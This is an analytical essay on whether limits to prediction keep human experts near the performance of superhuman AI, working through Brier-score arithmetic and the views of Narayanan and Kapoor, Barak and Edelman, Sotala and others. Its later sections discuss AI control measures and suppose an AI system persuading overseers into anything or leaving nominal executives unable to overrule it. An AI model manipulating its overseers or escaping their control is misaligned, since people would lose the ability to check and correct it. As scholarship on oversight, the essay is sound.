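# Whether limits on prediction keep human judgment competitive with superhuman AI

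## What limits skill in a noisy world

Many of the outcomes people most want to foresee, such as elections, wars or the course of an illness, depend partly on luck and partly on facts that nobody has, so even a skilled person makes some mistakes that no amount of thinking would have prevented. Artificial intelligence (AI) now outperforms people at a growing number of tasks, which raises the question of how far any mind can outdo a skilled person when luck and missing information decide much of the outcome. The answer affects how much authority people can keep. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base part of their case for lasting human control on the claim that people are already close to the limit of achievable skill in several such fields. Other writers think the limit is much higher.

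### Ceilings and headroom

The ceiling of a task is the best performance that any system could reach on it, however intelligent. Headroom is the distance between the best human performance and that ceiling. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) use both terms to question the common assumption that a superintelligence would have ample headroom at practically everything. They define a superintelligence as something with arbitrarily high cognitive ability that still has to obey the laws of physics. They have no doubt that many tasks leave it plenty of headroom, but they argue that some provably do not.

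Headroom can be small for two reasons. A task may be so easy that people already do it almost perfectly. Heninger and Johnson give the example of tic-tac-toe, where anyone who has learned the game can force a draw, so a perfect machine could do no better. Or a task may be so unpredictable that its ceiling is low and even a superintelligence can't do it well. The gap between person and machine is small in both cases, so measuring it alone doesn't show whether both are nearly always right or both are often wrong.

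*Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (Martin, Hofman and colleagues, 2016) gives a simple model of the low ceiling on prediction, in which success is the sum of luck and the stable qualities of a person or product. Even a forecaster who knows those qualities exactly can't explain the share of the variation in success that is due to luck, and no forecaster can do better. That share is close to zero in a "skill world" and close to one in a "luck world", where perfect knowledge of the competitors barely improves predictions. Tennis and athletics are near the skill end and roulette is at the luck end, with team sports, investing and business somewhere between.

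Returns to intelligence are the improvement in results when whoever does a task becomes more intelligent and all else stays equal. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, borrows the idea from economics in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). An air force needs planes and pilots, and once it has run out of planes, hiring more pilots does little good. Amodei proposes asking how much being smarter helps with a given task, and on what timescale. When headroom is small, the returns must be small too. They can also be small when headroom is large, because approaching the ceiling may require equipment or data that intelligence alone does not supply.

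### Scoring a forecast

Forecasting lets us make these ideas exact, because a forecast and its error can both be numbers. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) wanted a way to grade weather forecasts that gave forecasters no reason to misstate their beliefs. The present form of the Brier score for yes-or-no questions is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over all the questions. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25, which *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) uses as the baseline for no skill.

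Suppose an event has a true probability p and the forecaster states q. With probability p the event happens and the penalty is (1 − q)². With probability 1 − p it fails to happen and the penalty is q². The expected score is therefore

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The term (q − p)² measures the error in the forecaster's stated probability, and it is zero when the forecaster states p exactly. The term p(1 − p) does not contain q, so the forecaster cannot reduce it. If p = 0.7, a perfect forecaster still has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and one who says 0.6 has an expected score of 0.22. Rounding up to certainty is a much worse mistake, because it raises the expected score to 0.30, compared with 0.25 for saying 50%. Brier warned that forecasters who state only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them deceive only themselves.

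*On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) proves that a forecaster who knows the true probability of every event in any given set still expects a Brier score above zero if at least one of those probabilities is strictly between 0 and 1.

The floor depends on the questions. At even odds it is 0.25, and for an event with a 99% chance it is about 0.01. An expert who scores within 0.01 of the floor on both has equally little room to improve on either, in one case because the question is easy and in the other because it is close to a coin toss. A low Brier score by itself is therefore weak evidence of skill, since a forecaster can get one by answering easy questions. For this reason, *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), which tests AI models on 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, compares each score with the one a forecaster would get by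 using only the base rate, which is how often such events happen.

### Irreducible, given what?

The calculation so far treats 0.7 as a fact about the event alone, but it usually depends on the forecaster's information too. Suppose that half of the events in the 0.7 group really have a probability of 0.9 and the other half 0.5. A forecaster who can't tell the halves apart can do no better than say 0.7 every time, for an expected Brier score of 0.21. A forecaster who can tell them apart expects 0.09 on one half and 0.25 on the other, which averages to 0.17. Both reason flawlessly about the same events, so the difference in their scores comes entirely from the second forecaster's extra information.

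Irreducible error is the error that remains for the best possible predictor working from a given body of information, so it has no definite value until that information is specified. Brier gave an example of ten real forecasts, covering ten occasions on which rain fell three times. Someone who knew only that frequency, and so said 30% every time, would have scored 0.21 on today's scale (Brier's ran from 0 to 2, so his figures are halved here). The actual forecasts scored 0.095. Ten forecasts are too few to establish anyone's skill, but they show how the lowest error achievable with one body of information can be beaten with another.

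*Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) describes a standard statistical method for separating what a forecaster knows from how well the forecaster uses it. The method starts with the score a forecaster would earn by always predicting the average rate. It then subtracts resolution, which measures how well the forecasts separate likely cases from unlikely ones, and adds reliability, which measures how far the stated probabilities are from the observed frequencies. In the example, the starting score is 0.21, resolution is 0.04 and reliability is zero, which gives 0.17. A more intelligent forecaster with the same data can bring the reliability term to zero and raise resolution as far as the data allow, but raising it further requires new data.

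A look-up table shows why. It lists every combination of the recorded facts and how often the event followed each one. With enough cases, no method that uses only those facts can predict better than the table. *The Theory is Predictive, but is it Complete?* (2017) uses such tables as a benchmark for economic theories. With enough data, a table with an extra column predicts at least as well as the original, because the original averaged over whatever the extra column records. The 0.7 in the example is the average of 0.9 and 0.5. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) illustrates this with two groups of points that overlap when plotted by one measurement and separate cleanly when a second is added.

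New information lowers the floor on average, but it sometimes raises the floor for a particular event, and a better-informed forecaster is then right to be less sure. A forecaster who learns that an event is in the half with a 0.5 chance now expects a score of 0.25 on it, up from 0.21. *JUCAL* (2026) gives the example of a sale that looks almost certain to fall through on the recorded facts. Learning that the seller's address is a Park Avenue penthouse raises the chance that it will go through to nearer one half.

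The literature uses "irreducible" in two senses, and arguments about human limits can switch between them. In *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023) call error irreducible if it can be lowered only by changing the task, meaning what is predicted or which facts it is predicted from. A better method can reduce only the remaining "learning error". In *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, Yan and Rahal (2024) use the word only for the randomness that would remain if researchers had measured every relevant fact perfectly and found the true rule connecting those facts to the outcome. They add that nobody can know how close a field is to that point, because nobody knows what data will become collectible. Narayanan and Kapoor define the term by the inherent randomness of the phenomenon, which is closer to Yan and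 Rahal's sense.

The definition of the floor that specifies the available information is more useful for comparing a person with a machine. It separates how much better the machine could do with the facts the person already has from how much better it could do with every fact it can gather. An expert could be within 0.01 of the floor given the first set of facts and far from the floor given the second.

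### Randomness, chaos and missing data

In 1814 the French scholar Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force in nature and the position of every object, and could analyse it all. For such a mind, he wrote, nothing would be uncertain. If the world is as Laplace supposed, only ignorance and weak reasoning keep a forecaster from a perfect score. Real forecasters fall short for broadly three reasons, which differ in what anyone can do about them.

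Randomness means that there is no fact to know, so further study does not help. Quanta Magazine's *‘Next-Level’ Chaos Traces the True Limit of Predictability* (2025) explains that a quantum particle has no precise position when nobody is measuring it, so even Laplace's intellect could not know where it is.

In a chaotic system, such as the weather, small uncertainties about the present grow exponentially with time. The facts a forecaster needs exist, but nobody can measure them finely enough. Heninger and Johnson put the useful range of weather simulations at about ten days, after which historical averages for the place do better. Finer measurement extends the range somewhat. Chaos can also amplify randomness at the scale of atoms until it affects things people can see.

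Missing data is the most ordinary of the three. It covers facts that nobody had recorded, including some that did not exist yet. Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 families from a long-running American survey, after hundreds of researchers had tried to predict the children's school grades at age 15 from data that ended at age 9. One boy, whom they call Charles, attended an online school and mostly did well when he worked in the dining room. But during the term used to measure his grades, he worked in the basement, where he often played video games. His predicted grade average was 3.15, and he reported 1.75. His mother stopped him working in the basement, and his grades recovered. The data could not have included that term, because it had not happened yet when he was 9. In other cases, the missing fact was available at the time, but the survey left it out or recorded it only in coarse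 categories.

These are the gaps that effort can close, and how much intelligence helps depends on what the intelligent party is allowed to do. Amodei gives the example of particle physics, where ingenious people have produced many theories but lack the data to choose among them. A superintelligence given the same data might do little better. If it could speed up the construction of a larger accelerator, it would eventually have different data and face a different minimum error.

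Quanta Magazine describes another barrier to prediction, called undecidability. If a system is undecidable, no procedure can compute the answers to some questions about it, even with complete knowledge and unlimited computing power. In 1990, the physicist Cris Moore designed an imaginary pinball machine with this property. It requires placing the ball with infinite precision, which no real experiment can achieve, so the result has little bearing on forecasts about elections or patients.

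### Doing a task and judging it

Ceilings and headroom describe how well someone performs a task. Human evaluation, in which people decide whether an AI system's output or advice is good enough to accept, requires a separate ability to judge how well someone else has performed it. Judging can be far easier than performing, since a person who would lose every game to a chess program can still see from the board who won. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) bases a research programme for training AI systems on the assumption that, for many tasks, evaluating outcomes is easier than producing the right behaviour. It makes an exception for tasks with very few possible outcomes, such as yes-or-no questions. An evaluator given only a "yes" has no reasoning to inspect, and the obvious way to check the answer is to work it out again.

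A human expert who forecasts nearly as well as an AI system may still be unable to tell, on any given question, which of their two probabilities to believe. Suppose the system says 0.7, the expert says 0.6, and 0.7 is correct. When the forecasts are made, the expert has no independent evidence that the system is right. The outcome can also mislead. The event fails to happen three times in ten, and then the expert's squared error is 0.36 against the system's 0.49, so the worse forecast looks better. The system's average advantage is 0.01, and it takes roughly 340 independent questions of this kind before that advantage is twice its standard error, the usual margin for ruling out luck.

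Leike and colleagues think their assumption holds again when the user asks for an explanation along with the answer, since checking an explanation is usually easier than producing one. A reader can look up the facts cited in the explanation of a forecast, but it is harder to check whether the forecaster gave each fact the right weight. Two forecasters who agree on all the facts may still weigh them differently and arrive at different probabilities, such as 0.6 and 0.7.

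## The view that people are already near the limit

In an April 2025 essay, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor make the fullest case that skilled people already work near the limit of possible performance. They compare AI to electricity in importance and accept that its capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. But they doubt that AI can get far ahead of skilled people in many fields, because they think those fields leave little room for improvement.

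### Why chess is a poor guide

Chess programs are now so much stronger than any person that a human partner can hardly do better than accept their moves. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute this to speed, since good chess takes a lot of fast calculation and people calculate slowly. They think few real tasks depend on speed in this way. For those that do, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts, and people keep control of the whole system.

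"AI as Normal Technology" argues that in many fields irreducible error is high and human performance is "essentially near that limit". These two claims need separate evidence, because people can be well short of the lowest achievable error even when that error is high. Suppose that on a set of questions, predicting from the base rate alone gives an error score of 0.25, the best human forecasters score 0.24, and the lowest achievable score is 0.20. Even a perfect forecaster would often be surprised, but people have made only a fifth of the possible improvement over the base rate. An AI system that reached the lowest achievable score would improve on the base rate by five times as much as they do.

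They explain why they think people are already near the limit in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a follow-up they wrote after OpenAI released GPT-5. Forecasting, they say, has a fairly simple computational structure. Training and better data can improve forecasts enormously, but more computation does not, so a trained team of experts with simple software can extract almost everything the data offer. This is plausible for an election forecast that averages polls, where the arithmetic takes a computer a fraction of a second. It is less obvious for a question whose answer depends on thousands of documents in a dozen languages, because most of the time goes into reading, which people do slowly.

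### Two predictions and their qualifications

Narayanan and Kapoor turn the general claim into two predictions. The first is that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly teams of people, and especially teams with simple automated tools. An AI system that beat the general public or a lone expert would therefore not refute the strongest version of this prediction. The second is that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own self-interest.

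The condition about self-interest is important to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. They discuss *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, a study in which language models tried to persuade volunteers. In some tests the volunteers only had to say whether they believed a claim, so they gave up nothing. In others they gave up little, such as a £20 bonus that went to charity, and people often give to charity without any pressure. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that success in such tests is little evidence of whether a model could talk someone into a dangerous act.

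Narayanan and Kapoor admit that their predictions are not yet precise, because it is unclear how much to allow for minor human failings, such as poor calibration in forecasting and limited patience in persuasion. The reliability term of the Brier score measures calibration. A team whose 90% forecasts come true 80% of the time loses an average of 0.01 on the Brier score for each of those forecasts. An AI system with no more information than the team would win by that margin if it stated its probabilities correctly. It is also unclear whether to count a chatbot's advantage if it succeeded mainly because it could keep talking for hours. Until someone sets a threshold, either side can cite a modest AI lead as support. Narayanan and Kapoor attach no probabilities to their predictions and describe their whole picture as the median outcome they expect.

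### Three kinds of human limit

The general thesis covers more than forecasting and persuasion, so it needs a way to classify other tasks. In slides for a talk about the essay, Narayanan divides the limits on human ability into computational limits (chess), intrinsic limits (writing) and knowledge limits (medical research). He states the thesis as "most tasks aren't like chess".

The slides don't define computational, intrinsic and knowledge limits, but their examples suggest definitions. People face a computational limit when more calculation would produce a better result but they can't do enough of it. An intrinsic limit seems to lie in the task. For example, once an essay is very good, it is hard to say what a vastly better one would be like. A knowledge limit comes from facts that nobody has discovered. This fits the original essay, in which Narayanan and Kapoor expect that new scientific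 and social knowledge will often require experiments on people, from drug trials to economic policies. Societies will restrict how far anyone can expand such experiments, so intelligence can't speed them up without limit.

Chess leaves plenty of room to improve on human performance, while writing, on this account, leaves little. Medical research may leave an enormous amount, since many diseases have no cure, but it resembles Amodei's example of particle physics. Researchers are near a data limit, the most anyone could do with existing measurements, and a system that designed better trials would raise that limit faster. Narayanan could therefore be right that most tasks are unlike chess, even if AI made very large gains in the tasks that depend on new knowledge.

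### Why longer plans might reward intelligence less

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Barak and Edelman assume for the sake of argument that a future AI system will far outperform all of today's humans across many fields. They expect AI to surpass people at software engineering, hacking and parts of science, but they argue that its advantage in running companies or countries would be slight.

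Barak and Edelman claim that skill at processing information brings diminishing returns as it takes longer to find out whether a piece of work is any good. People can judge a program or a bridge design on its merits soon after it is finished, and engineers can test a design's stability before anyone builds it. But nobody can assess a company's strategy for the next decade with confidence until the company has carried it out.

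They illustrate the claim with a curve, which they call a cartoon. The further ahead a forecaster looks, the more uncertain events become, and the more skill and data it takes to predict them well. At some point the forecaster's error levels off at that of a simple rule of thumb, such as quoting the long-run average. Past that point even a very sophisticated forecaster can't beat the rule, which anyone can apply. They expect errors to level off this way in any system that behaves chaotically, such as the weather or the economy. They quote the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, who advises forecasters to concentrate on questions in a "Goldilocks zone" between those that simple rules can answer and those that nobody can.

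A calculation with the Brier score shows how the best possible forecaster's advantage over the base rate can shrink as the forecast horizon lengthens. Suppose that events of some kind happen 30% of the time, so that always forecasting 30% gives an expected score of 0.21. A month ahead, the best possible forecaster can sort the events into two equal groups with chances of 50% and 10%, which gives an expected score of 0.17. A year ahead, the best possible groups have chances of 35% and 25%, and the expected score is 0.2075. The advantage over someone who always says 30% therefore falls from 0.04 at one month to 0.0025 at one year.

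The curve has the right shape for any system that becomes harder to predict further into the future, but Barak and Edelman do not estimate how far ahead forecasts about companies or wars reach the plateau. If the plateau begins at ten years, an AI system could have a large advantage over most of the period for which companies and governments plan.

They illustrate the argument with two imaginary competing firms. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and AI runs the other entirely. An AI adviser recommends a decision and explains how it will improve something the executive can understand. For example, it might recommend selling at a loss to gain market share. An AI chief executive might instead follow a plan that has no short explanation, like a chess program that sacrifices its queen because of a vast tree of possible replies. The firm would have to trust the plan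 blindly and stick with it to get any benefit.

Barak and Edelman doubt that such plans would be worth much, because the real world keeps departing from the expected branches. Like Leike and colleagues, they also assume that checking something is usually easier than producing it. For example, quantum mechanics took thousands of years to discover, but undergraduates can now learn it. In their account, noise therefore helps people keep control by removing the advantage of plans too elaborate to explain, and people can still check the plans that an AI system can explain.

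This argument has gaps. A chief executive who can't see far ahead can still do well by noticing changes sooner than rivals and responding better, and noise doesn't obviously make that less valuable. A reader commenting on the essay added that Barak and Edelman's argument fails if an AI system finds even one kind of elaborate strategy that works. They allow that an AI executive might have a superhuman gut feeling it could not explain, but they saw no evidence for this in the deep learning of 2022. They also wrote that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, had achieved little outside games and similarly simple settings. Developers now routinely use it to train models that write software and prove theorems, so that part of their evidence is out of date.

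### Cognitive scores of Swedish leaders

As evidence about people, Barak and Edelman use Swedish men's cognitive scores from army entrance exams, taken from a study by Dal Bó and colleagues. They count politicians and chief executives as the people with long-horizon jobs.

| Occupation | Cognitive score | Standard deviations above average | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 679 |
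| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530 |
| Political scientists | 6.8 | 0.9 | 513 |

Barak and Edelman argue that if fast information processing were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scores on cognitive tests, about three standard deviations above average. The typical head of a large firm is only in about the top 20%. Heads of the largest firms also scored lower than doctors, though they earned three times as much.

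This is weak evidence about AI. Every group in the table lies within one standard deviation of every other, so the comparison can't show what would happen far outside the human range. Boards and voters also choose leaders for other qualities, such as ambition, connections and the ability to win people over. Few candidates are extreme in all of these, so the people who get the job may have only fairly high scores even if intelligence helps a great deal. Barak and Edelman reply that firms which pay so much would already have hired cleverer executives if that brought better results. But there may be no candidate who has every other desirable quality and a score in the top 0.1%.

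Barak and Edelman's test would also exclude medicine, which they themselves treat as a field that demands high cognitive skill. Doctors average 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, far short of three. Among the chief executives, scores rise with the size of the firm, from 5.8 to 6.7. Intelligence may matter more in bigger jobs, or larger firms may only have a wider choice of candidates.

### AI against people who use AI

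The Swedish men took their examinations without help, but Narayanan and Kapoor think AI should not be compared with unaided people. Modern humans differ little in biology from their distant ancestors, yet they can alter the planet's climate because they have inherited knowledge and tools. They would count as superintelligent by the standards of people without technology. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that AI is not more intelligent, in any useful sense, than people who use AI. Barak and Edelman similarly argue that Newton achieved more than Archimedes because he was born later and could build on more knowledge, and that individual intelligence has not held humanity back since language developed.

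In the follow-up, Narayanan and Kapoor use this idea to answer Scott Alexander, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario, who had objected that evolution never shaped people to be perfect forecasters. They reply that they meant trained people with modern tools, and that the irreducible error of forecasting can change over time. Better polling lowers it, and AI may help discover better ways to train forecasters.

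That reply switches to the other sense of "irreducible", in which the floor depends on the available data. This makes the claim easier to defend, but if the floor keeps falling, people will stay close to it only by getting new data and methods about as quickly as AI systems do.

Anyone allowed to copy the AI system's answer can, by definition, do as well as the system, even at chess, so that comparison doesn't test the person's own judgment. Barak and Edelman note that teams of people and chess programs consistently beat programs alone in tournaments during the 1990s and 2000s. No major tournament of this kind seems to have taken place since AlphaZero, a program that learned by playing against itself, and they presume that the human partner would now be unnecessary. The forecasting prediction avoids the problem of copying because it assumes people have only simple tools.

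Narayanan raises the same difficulty about business in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Ajeya Cotra, who studies risks from advanced AI. He questions whether an AI system could be superhuman at running a company at all, since success means having an edge over rivals and the rivals would have the same AI. Barak and Edelman argue that extra intelligence stops helping, whereas Narayanan's point holds even if it helps a great deal, as long as everyone has it.

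Cotra answers that people might then be chief executives in name only, because any firm that overruled its AI would lose to firms that did not. Narayanan agrees that businesses are coming to depend on AI but is not sure that this is a safety risk. He says that running a company without it would be like running one today without the internet, which would be absurd. The comparison fits a tool that executives rely on and can still direct, but not Cotra's case of an adviser they can't overrule without losing to competitors. Narayanan thinks it is premature to reason about companies that AI runs completely.

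### Intelligence as a conversion ratio

François Chollet, an AI researcher who designs tests of machine intelligence, gives a more general reason to expect a limit. In tweets in March 2026, he suggested that intelligence is a conversion ratio with an optimum, and that raising it is like making a ball rounder. Once the ball is nearly round, further work makes little difference. He thinks clever individuals are close to the optimum but not quite at it. He also expects machines to have faster processing, unlimited working memory and perfect recall, but thinks people can get most of these benefits from external tools.

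The idea goes back to his *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. The measure covers a range of tasks and accounts for how much the system already knew and how much experience it needed. If two learners reach the same standard at an unfamiliar game, one after ten practice games and the other after a thousand, the first is more intelligent by this measure. This efficiency can have a maximum, because no learner can extract more information from ten games than they contain.

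Even if there is a maximum, people may not be near it. In the 2019 paper Chollet saw no reason in principle to treat human efficiency as the upper bound, so his later suggestion that people are close to it needs its own evidence. Equal efficiency also would not mean equal skill, because skill depends on the amount of experience too. Barak and Edelman estimate that a typical worker takes in about two million tokens (words or parts of words) a year, and that future AI systems will train on about a trillion. At that rate, the worker would need 500,000 years to take in as much as the system. A machine could therefore learn far less from each page than a person does and still end up knowing much more.

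### From near-parity to control

The argument matters for safety because, Narayanan and Kapoor write, the problem of controlling AI systems is "much more tractable" if those systems are not meaningfully more capable than people with AI assistance. They add that this holds especially if fears of superhuman persuasion prove unfounded. An AI system that could talk its overseers into anything would defeat any safeguard that relied on their judgment.

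Narayanan and Kapoor describe the danger as a chain in which growing capability gives AI systems more power, which leads to a loss of human control. People who expect superintelligence generally doubt that anyone could keep a very capable system from gaining power, so they concentrate on alignment, meaning efforts to make a system act in human interests even if it becomes powerful. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent the system from gaining power.

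They don't want people to approve every decision, because the approvers would either approve everything without checking it or lose out to less careful competitors. They prefer audits, monitoring that alerts a person when something looks wrong, automatic cut-offs, strict limits on what a system can access, and designs that make its actions reversible. They also suggest using simpler, more reliable AI systems to watch more capable ones, and they expect a growing share of human jobs to involve this kind of oversight. In the follow-up, they say that control without alignment doesn't seem particularly hard and needs no scientific breakthrough.

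Some of these measures do not depend on people being near the limit. Withholding access to a bank account restricts a brilliant system as much as a mediocre one, provided that it can't get around the restriction. But auditing a system's forecasts or treatment plans requires an auditor who can recognise a bad one. The claim that people are near the limit therefore matters most for auditing, though even near-equal skill may not be enough.

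### How the position stood in late 2026

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan restated the outlook in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), while announcing a research organisation called STABL. They argue that advanced AI is a transformative general-purpose technology, and that human and organisational change will limit the pace of its effects more than progress in capabilities will. They also argue that institutions provide stability but need serious reform, and that managing the risks requires many defences besides alignment, above all a society that can withstand shocks. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly.

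There is no mention in the four theses of irreducible error or of people being near a ceiling. The argument now rests mostly on bottlenecks outside the AI system. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years, and Kapoor and colleagues want to find out how to make trials faster. This kind of argument can hold even where machines have overtaken people. Narayanan's slides use radiology as an example. He sees no identified capability at which radiologists outperform AI, yet projections show the profession growing for decades. Narayanan and Kapoor had already said in the follow-up that their economic and safety arguments are largely separate and that a reader can accept one without the other. Slow change in hospitals and offices would therefore not be evidence that people are near the limit of skill.

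Kapoor and colleagues do see one large weakness in current AI, a "growing chasm" between its performance on verifiable tasks, where someone can check success quickly and reliably, and on open-ended ones. For example, they had AI agents write research papers, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the results. The team plans to repeat the test as the models improve.

This gives people an advantage for a different reason from the one in the 2025 essay. Irreducible error would limit every possible system, but better training might remove present systems' weakness at open-ended work. If the reviewers could tell that the papers were poor, the agents were well below the best possible performance on that task. The rejections don't show how far below it the reviewers are.

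### The premises the argument needs

The route from a noisy world to lasting human control has several steps, and any of them could fail while the others held:

1. In the fields that matter, much of the remaining error is irreducible, even for an AI system that can gather data of its own.
2. The best people, working in trained teams with simple tools, are already close to that floor.
3. Most of the tasks on which power and safety depend are more like forecasting an election than like playing chess.
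4. Intelligence adds little to long-range plans, and an AI system can't make up for this by reacting faster or by running better experiments.
5. A small advantage on one decision remains small after thousands of decisions.
6. People get the data and tools they need about as soon as AI systems do, and they contribute judgment of their own instead of copying the system's answer.
7. People who are nearly as good as an AI system at a task can tell when its work is too poor to accept.

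## The view that the limit lies far above people

Many writers who expect AI to far surpass people accept that prediction has limits but deny that people are close to them. Kaj Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2017), defends this position by examining what human experts do well and how much better a machine could do it.

### What the argument from unpredictability leaves open

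Sotala is answering two earlier sceptics, Anderson (2010) and Lawrence (2016). They argue that the number of possible futures grows so fast that predicting each further step takes many times more computation than the last, and that small errors in the starting data grow until they overwhelm the forecast. Sotala's 2016 draft quotes Lawrence's argument that past a certain time frame, more computing power doesn't help because uncertainty dominates, and that this limit on prediction also limits how intelligent any decision can be.

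Sotala grants that the limits are real but replies that they don't show that people are near them, or that a machine would take long to go from below human ability to above it. Suppose that each extra month of foresight takes ten times as much computation. A machine with a million times a person's computing power could then predict only six months further ahead, but that is a large lead over someone who can predict two months ahead. The example ignores errors in the data, which computation can't remove. Where those errors limit prediction, the machine's advantage depends on whether people already extract everything that the data contain.

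### What experts have that novices lack

Sotala treats intelligence as the ability to learn, from little data, which actions will best further one's goals, so he turns to research on how people become experts. Novices try to reason through all the options and often do badly, because they don't know which facts matter. Experts have learned many patterns, which psychologists call mental representations, that let them see at once what is happening, what to expect next and what to do. In an unfamiliar situation, they combine these patterns into a mental simulation of how it might develop.

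One of Sotala's examples, from the psychologist Gary Klein, is a fire lieutenant whose crew was spraying water on a kitchen fire. The water had little effect, and the room was too hot and too quiet for a fire of that kind. He ordered everyone out without knowing why, and the floor collapsed behind them. The fire was in a basement he hadn't known about. He first attributed his decision to extrasensory perception, but he had noticed that the scene didn't fit the pattern of a kitchen fire.

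Practice builds such patterns only if it comes with feedback. Sotala reproduces a list by Shanteau (1992) that sorts professions by how well their experts perform. Weather forecasters, chess masters and accountants do well, while parole officers, stockbrokers and intelligence analysts do badly. Weather forecasters repeatedly predict the same kinds of event and soon learn whether they were right, but an intelligence analyst may face a new kind of question each time and never find out.

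Feedback helps only if there is something to learn. Kahneman and Klein (2009), whom Sotala also draws on, say that a field has high validity when observable cues have stable relationships with what happens next. They rate validity as fairly high in medicine and firefighting, and as practically zero for predictions of individual stock prices and long-term political forecasts. A field can have high validity and still involve a lot of luck. In poker, for example, the best moves reliably improve a player's chances but don't guarantee a win.

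Experts can therefore fail because their field has no regularities, in which case a machine will fail too. They can also fail because they lack the feedback to learn regularities that do exist, and a machine might learn those from thousands of past cases. In a passage that the 2016 draft quotes, Kahneman and Klein choose the first explanation for long-term political forecasting. Philip Tetlock had found that experienced experts did no better at it than untrained newspaper readers, and Kahneman and Klein conclude that the task is impossible. But experts and novices would also do equally badly if there were regularities that neither group had learned.

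Tetlock's later work suggests that a profession's record can be a poor guide to the limit on prediction. His Good Judgment Project ran a contest to forecast world events and identified "superforecasters", people whose records were among the most accurate. They reportedly did about 30% better than intelligence analysts who could read secret material. The figure comes from an unnamed participant quoted in a newspaper column. The agencies have neither confirmed nor denied it, though Tetlock believes it. If it is right, the analysts were well short of the limit on these questions, but it doesn't show how far short the superforecasters were.

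### How far a machine could extend expertise

Sotala divides expertise into recognising patterns and using them in simulations, and he thinks a machine could improve on people at both. Models much like an expert's could be enough if the machine had more of them and could combine more at once.

Klein found that people's mental simulations usually involve about three causes and six steps. In one of his cases, a professor used inflation, unemployment and the exchange rate to predict how Poland's economy would respond to the move from socialism to a market economy. He got much of it right, while less skilled experts named only two of these factors and produced no simulation. His main mistake was to believe the government's promises to close unproductive plants ruthlessly, when it was actually more cautious. Someone with an explicit model could add that caution as a fourth factor and rerun it.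 Computer models already handle thousands of variables, although Sotala expects that combining many different kinds of model would take far more computing power.

A machine could also research several parts of a question in parallel and pool the results. Human teams already benefit from doing this. In the first year of the Good Judgment Project, teams' Brier scores were 0.025 to 0.05 better than those of individuals with similar training, and in the second year they were 0.01 to 0.04 better. These figures are half the published ones, which use the 0-to-2 scale. But each team member had to read much of the same material, and members could share what they learned only as fast as they could write and read. Sotala suggests that a machine without these delays might gain more.

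Sotala disputes the sceptics' implication that considering more factors soon stops being worth the effort, pointing out that superforecasters were more accurate 300 days ahead than the other participants were 100 days ahead. At least some of them spent only a few hours a day on a large number of questions, so they probably didn't consider vastly more factors than everyone else. They also distinguished between chances as close as 3% and 4%, and their forecasts became less accurate when rounded to the nearest 5%. Sotala infers that a machine able to weigh more considerations might make still finer distinctions.

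These findings compare good forecasters with less good ones. They show that most participants missed a lot of usable information, but not whether the superforecasters were already at the limit. Forecasters at the limit would also beat the others when predicting three times as far ahead, and would also lose accuracy if they rounded their forecasts.

Sotala is cautious about how easily a machine could acquire these advantages. Human working memory may depend on telling relevant information from irrelevant, so a designer couldn't enlarge a machine's equivalent just by adding memory chips. But he also cites an observation by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, that the human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, so large gains in ability have not always required exponentially more hardware. Barak and Edelman would credit much of that gain to culture, since they think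 people's ability to pass on knowledge arguably matters more than the gap in individual intelligence.

The published paper calls the size of AI's likely advantage in prediction "unclear". The abstract of the 2016 draft was bolder, saying that the limits of prediction hardly seemed to put a meaningful upper bound on AI and that AI might even master fields that are now too hard for people. The published abstract drops both claims and says only that AI could substantially improve on human intelligence.

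### An argument that would also rule out people

In its most general form, the argument from unpredictability rules out too much. The argument is that plans depend on prediction and much of the world is chaotic, so no mind could plan well enough to dominate its surroundings. None of these steps is specific to machines, so a sceptic could have used them before humans evolved to conclude, wrongly, that no animal would ever dominate the planet.

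Defenders of a low limit can repair their argument by adding that people have by now found most of the world's usable regularities, such as the seasons and the movements of the stars, and that what remains is mostly noise. On this view, early humans' success doesn't show what a machine could achieve today, because they had all of those regularities left to find. The objection also has little force against Narayanan and Kapoor, who made a claim about particular fields, including forecasting and persuasion, and never argued from chaos in general.

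However, the added premise is hard to establish. It can't be so strong that it rules out further human progress, which almost everyone expects. It must also account for the possibility of making a disorderly system more orderly instead of predicting it. And there seems to be no general reason to think that few regularities remain undiscovered.

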